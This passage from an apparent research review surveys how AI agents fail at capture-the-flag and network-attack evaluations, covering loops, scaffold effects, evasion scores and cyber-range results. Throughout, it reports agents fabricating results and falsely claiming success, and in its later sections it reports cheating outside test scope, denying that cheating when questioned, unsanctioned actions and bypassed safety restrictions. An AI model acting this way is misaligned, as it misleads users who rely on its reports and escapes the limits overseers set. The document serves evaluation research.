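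Recalling a whole flag is therefore a real but fairly small problem in these tests. Remembering how to solve a task may matter more, and it is harder to detect because the agent still carries out the attack and gets the flag from the target. According to the survey by He et al., CTFusion, which used models from 2024 and 2025, detected 71 cases of memorisation.

### When there is no flag to check

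Fabrication has almost no effect on a solve rate because the evaluator rejects any made-up flag, but the transcript shows how the agent described its answer. Suppose two agents submit the same invented flag on Countersign. One writes that it couldn't decode the number and is guessing, and the other writes that its script recovered the flag from the service. Both score zero, but only the second would mislead someone who relied on its report.

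A model may report a false result because it failed to distinguish tool output from other text, so a false report doesn't prove intent to deceive. Either way, a user who can't check the result is misled. Users can't check it in most real security tests, because a company's network contains no secret string that proves an attack worked.

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, on ten websites with flaws modelled on real ones. The models solved nine of the ten when they had flags to find. The companies observed that without a clear sign of success, agents tended to report flaws that weren't there, exaggerate minor findings and have trouble telling useful access from noise. On Countersign, an agent asked only for a security report might describe the open port as a critical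 flaw and never find out how to answer the service.

A flag also gives the agent a reason to continue. Wiz Research and Irregular note that a strict test of success kept agents working when they might have stopped after a few partial findings. The observation is plausible, but they don't report measuring it. They don't say how often agents made false reports, and even their broader test, in which agents had to choose their own targets across a whole domain, used flags to measure success.

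Yang and colleagues counted false claims of success in their tests of interactive programs, described earlier, though those tests used 2024 models doing system administration. Such claims fell from 15 per cent of attempts with closed input to 4 per cent with Receipt. The models were the same in both conditions, so the drop shows that many false claims came from missing information rather than from a fixed tendency to overstate results.

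A scaffold could also require the agent to support each claim with a quotation from the tool output, and then check that the quotation is in the log. *Reveree* already imposes a similar rule on its LLM judge. Such a check would have caught the zsteg result that Model E invented. It wouldn't stop an agent from quoting a real scan that found an open port and calling the port a critical flaw, so someone would still have to judge how serious each finding was.

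## How the failures changed with better models and scaffolds

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 Cybench tasks. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94 per cent of its attempts at 39 of them. The second test also used a different scaffold and allowed far more steps, so the better model may account for only part of the gain. To see what a better model or a better scaffold fixes, researchers have to change one at a time and keep the tasks the same.

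Shares of failures can mislead, because one kind of failure can make up a larger share of the total even as it becomes less common. Suppose an older model fails 80 of 100 attempts, and 16 of those failures happen because it can't exploit a flaw it has found. A newer model fails 20 of the same 100 attempts, 8 of them for that reason. Failed exploits have risen from 20 to 40 per cent of all failures, although their number has fallen from 16 to 8.

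### The 2023 baseline

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published one of the earliest detailed lists of agent failures in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It ran four agents once on each of 12 tasks. The tasks, which were not CTF challenges, ranged from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. When a model refused, a person edited its reply so that it carried on, so the results include almost no refusals.

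The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, and the paper briefly describes what went wrong in each of the others. The table counts the descriptions that mention a loop or repeated mistakes. The paper refers to the agents by number in its results, but their tools and the case studies indicate which agent each number refers to.

| Agent | Completed | Not completed | Loop or repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
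| GPT-4, simple scaffold | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Early version of GPT-4, delegating scaffold | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4, delegating scaffold | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 1.3, delegating scaffold | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Kinniment and colleagues report that more than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. That agent was evidently GPT-4 with a scaffold that let it browse the web and delegate subtasks to copies of itself. Across all four agents, loops and repeated mistakes accounted for only 11 of 39 uncompleted tasks (28 per cent).

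The same model looped far less often in the simple scaffold, which only ran shell commands. Web browsing explains part of the difference, since two of the six loops happened during browsing. The final version of GPT-4 completed more tasks than the early version but also looped more, in nearly the same scaffold. These comparisons are rough because each task was run only once. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which encourages loops.

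They thought loops might respond to small changes in temperature, fine-tuning or scaffolding, but were "unlikely to improve predictably as language models scale".

### Small and frontier models in 2026

Later work supports the point about fine-tuning. Training more than halved the rate at which one small model got stuck, but too many passes through a tiny dataset doubled the rate for another.

The best evidence on scale comes from the October 2026 study by Suvarna and colleagues, which kept the tasks and scaffold fixed. The tasks were again general command-line work, such as configuring systems and processing data, rather than CTF tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B each have 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, of which 40 billion are active at a time.

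Repeating steps, disobeying the task's instructions, and not checking the result well enough were among the most frequent problems for every model. Both small models showed all three in a larger share of their failures than GLM-5.2 did. Carrying on after the task was finished or clearly hopeless was about equally common in small and large models.

GLM-5.2, the larger model, repeated itself less, but repetition was still one of its main failures. The true difference may be bigger, because GLM-5.2's failures come from harder tasks, where an agent presumably has more chances to repeat itself. But three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. No CTF study seems to have tested whether repetition declines predictably with model size by counting it across a series of increasingly large models in the same scaffold.

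Suvarna and colleagues also counted how often agents looped back to a failed approach after a context overflow, a failure mode they had added specifically for small models. This occurred in at most 2.8 per cent of failed attempts in the main scaffold, which doesn't compact the history. The problem could be more common in scaffolds that do, because a summary may leave out the failed approach.

Many of the small models' failures were on tasks they could sometimes solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder of the two task sets, Tmax-9B succeeded in 31.5 per cent of single attempts but solved 61.8 per cent of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. That is about the same as GLM-5.2's success rate on single attempts, 62.3 per cent.

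The small models were also worse at predicting their own success. On the easier set, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and GLM-5.2 by 13. In one task involving a server with token-based logins, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### The other weaknesses from 2023

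Kinniment and colleagues also reported that agents made up results, proposed implausible plans, misdiagnosed errors and had a poor grasp of their own situation. These weaknesses have changed at different rates.

**Confusion about the scaffold** has mostly disappeared. Some 2023 agents cut their own output short by writing the end-of-command marker mid-sentence. Wei and colleagues, using a 2024 model, still attributed 7 to 31 per cent of failures to replies that the scaffold couldn't parse. In *Reveree*, which used models from 2025 and 2026, tool errors of all kinds ended only 4 per cent of failed runs. Structured tool calls probably explain much of the drop, although the two studies also differ in tasks and models.

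**Making up answers and giving up early** became less common in the UK AI Security Institute's transcript study, which used the same scaffold and tasks for nine models. Neither had disappeared by 2026.

Agents have continued to **lose credentials**. In 2023, agents delegated tasks without passing on the account details their sub-agents needed. Reviewers of studies from 2025 and 2026 still found agents losing passwords and sessions between the stages of an attack.

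**Misdiagnosis** also persists, but one comparison suggests a recent improvement. The security research group SentinelLabs asked models to investigate the sabotage malware Fast16 in eight stages, with new evidence repeatedly contradicting the model's earlier conclusions. MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 analysed individual pieces well but stalled, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in three runs. This is only one case, and although malware analysis resembles reverse-engineering tasks, it doesn't involve breaking into anything.

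### The model's share and the scaffold's

To separate the effects of models and scaffolds, researchers need to run every model in every scaffold. Deng and colleagues did this with four models and five hacking scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of the 104 XBOW web tasks that each pairing solved, taking the best of three trials.

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
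|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
| **Average** | **32** | **44** | **39** | **41** |
| **Best minus worst** | **12** | **9** | **9** | **9** |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 6 to 15 percentage points depending on the scaffold, and 11 on average. Replacing the worst scaffold with the best added 12 points with GPT-4o and 9 with GPT-5. On these tasks, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o in VulnBot solved nearly as many tasks as GPT-5 in AutoPT.

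Deng and colleagues conclude that scaffolds are converging, because the relative gap in success rate between the best and worst, (best − worst) / worst, fell from 44 per cent with GPT-4o to 22.5 per cent with GPT-5. But much of that fall occurred because the worst scaffold's success rate, the denominator, rose. The absolute gap shrank by 3 percentage points, or about three tasks. Failure rates show little convergence, since the worst scaffold failed 1.20 times as often as the best with GPT-4o and 1.18 times as often with GPT-5.

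Their evidence from the 13 practice machines is weaker still. They report that the gap between scaffolds narrowed from two machines to one with GPT-5, which compromised seven or eight depending on the scaffold. That comparison leaves out Cochise, which compromised four machines with every model. With Cochise included, the gap widened from two to four.

### Why an aid can lose its value

Deng and colleagues' explanation for convergence is plausible, though their figures support it only modestly. Many scaffolds include features that compensate for specific weaknesses of early models. PentestGPT summarises the history because those models had small context windows. Other scaffolds divide the work among specialised agents because early models had trouble following long instructions, or retrieve tool manuals because the models didn't know the tools.

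An aid can rescue only those attempts that would have failed because of the weakness it addresses. It also has costs, which don't shrink as the model improves. Tool documentation takes up context, and it can point the agent to the wrong technique. These invented figures for 100 tasks show the effect:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed for lack of tool knowledge | 20 | 4 |
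| Of those, tasks that the documentation rescues | 15 | 3 |
| Other tasks that the documentation spoils | 3 | 3 |
| Net gain from the documentation | 12 | 0 |

An aid should stay useful longer if it gives the model something that better reasoning can't replace. Cochise includes ready-made attacks on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on most Windows company networks. With each of the four models, it compromised at least one more machine than any rival on the GOAD practice network. Its specialisation didn't help on the other two benchmarks.

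Even ready-made tools may become less valuable if models can build their own, as two of OpenAI's newest models did in a test described below.

### Where scaffolds still matter

Stronger evidence against convergence comes from the command-line tasks. Suvarna and colleagues ran their three models in four scaffolds and averaged the scores, out of 100, over three trials:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus 2 | vanillux2agent | OpenHands |
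|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.0 | 40.1 | 43.1 | 25.0 |
| Tmax-9B | 57.7 | 47.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 79.7 | 72.8 |

GLM-5.2's score still varied by 11 points across scaffolds, about as much as Tmax-9B's. It lost 1.7 times as many points in OpenHands as in Terminus 2. Among the small models, the largest ratio was 1.3.

Terminus 2 was the best scaffold for GLM-5.2 and the worst for Tmax-9B. It requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal and write commands in a complicated format, which the researchers think is hard for small models. If so, some scaffolds become more useful as models improve.

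GPT-5.4's uneven results across scaffolds in *CREBench*, described earlier, point the same way for hacking tasks.

Rankings of models without a proper scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to what they can do with one. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) had 18 American and Chinese models attack a company network and scored them from the network's logs. The models had no supporting software and issued commands one at a time, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. According to the article's title, adding inexpensive software overturned the ranking.

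### Zero Energy

The strongest models of late 2026 have completed long attacks that earlier models failed to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

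The institute then built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The median times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

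| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

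Deng and colleagues argued that planning over more than ten steps would remain a problem however powerful the model, and that agents would need better architecture to solve it. Zero Energy is strong evidence against the first claim. The Astra models planned and revised attacks for many hours, and no loop, lost password or bad lead stopped any of their completed runs. The range doesn't measure how much the scaffold contributed, but assuming the institute ran all three models in similar set-ups, changing the model was enough to turn consistent failure into consistent success.

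GPT-6.2 Astra may sometimes fail at such attacks, even though it succeeded in all 12 runs. A model that failed one run in ten would have a 28 per cent chance of 12 successes in a row. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes features that made the test easier. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it didn't give them login details. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones.

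GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to assess. Thesis9 reports that the institute said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, so its failures could reflect too small a budget, weaker skills, or both.

### What GPT-6 Astra still fails at

Neither Astra model failed a completed run in Zero Energy, so its results don't show how they fail. Harder tests from the security company Irregular give some indication. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attempted 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which involve attacking current software and hardware that have no planted flaws. It solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same set.

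| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the testers' predictions of difficulty didn't match its results. Irregular doesn't say how the model failed the 140 unsolved challenges. Some of the products in those challenges may have no flaw that would let an attacker reach the goal, in which case even a perfect agent would fail.

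The model also remained inconsistent on long attacks. In CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, it succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios, but its average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at those nine.

Agents hardly improved at evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent both for simulated network attacks and for finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent for evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent on the same evasion tasks. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported evasion scores of 56 per cent for Sol and 54 per cent for GPT-5.5.

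GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 shorter tasks. Both must have been evasion tasks, because it succeeded in every attempt at the other kinds. The lack of progress on evasion may be partly because attackers often can't tell when they have set off an alarm. An agent can fix an exploit that crashes, but it gets little feedback when a monitoring tool silently records its presence. Standard CTF tasks rarely test evasion, and Zero Energy had no defenders who would respond to an alarm.

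Irregular also found that Sol performed worse when a task required quick decisions or sustained logic. It didn't report this weakness for GPT-6 Astra, whose higher CyScenarioBench score suggests at least some improvement in long attacks.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. OpenAI says this means the model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular concludes that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Both assessments can be right if some well-protected systems are not fully hardened, but neither defines the boundary precisely.

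### Cheating and other new problems

Unlike most failures, cheating can raise an agent's solve rate, because the agent may still reach the flag. The UK AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it pursues its goal by doing something that the instructions forbid or that lies outside the scope of the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it.

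According to OpenAI, Sol took two unsanctioned actions in one of the institute's exercises while looking for a way into a simulated network. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. The institute thinks this omission may have contributed to the actions.

Cheating may have become more common because stronger agents can find more ways around an obstacle, such as leaving their test environment when the rules forbid it. But researchers may also have started counting cheating that older models did too. An agent in *CTFusion*, which used models from 2024 and 2025, had already read a flag from a public copy of the benchmark. The two explanations are hard to separate without the same measurement on older models.

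Outside CTF tests, too, strong models still skip checks and make overconfident guesses. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of problems in 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5 for everyday work. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts, and bypassed safety restrictions. Solve rates on CTF tasks could improve even if models kept guessing.

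### How far the failure studies lag

Detailed studies of failed hacking attempts trail the newest models by months or more:

| Study | Newest models whose failures it examined |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's transcript study | Models released by May 2025 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Nishizaka and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
| Fujiwara and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 |
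| Benkraouda and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 |
| *CyberBinGym* | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 |

None of them covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card. Those evaluations include tests of exploit development, the skill that most often held Opus 5 back in *CyberBinGym*.

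The percentages in these studies therefore can't be applied to the newest models. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, and an improvement that large could easily change which failures are most common. The system cards and test reports for the new models mostly give success rates rather than reasons for failure.

Transcripts of the attempts at Irregular's 140 unsolved challenges would be a good place to look for the answer. Publishing them could be risky, however, because a failed attempt may still reveal a real flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed. For the same reason, Irregular describes GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks only in general terms.
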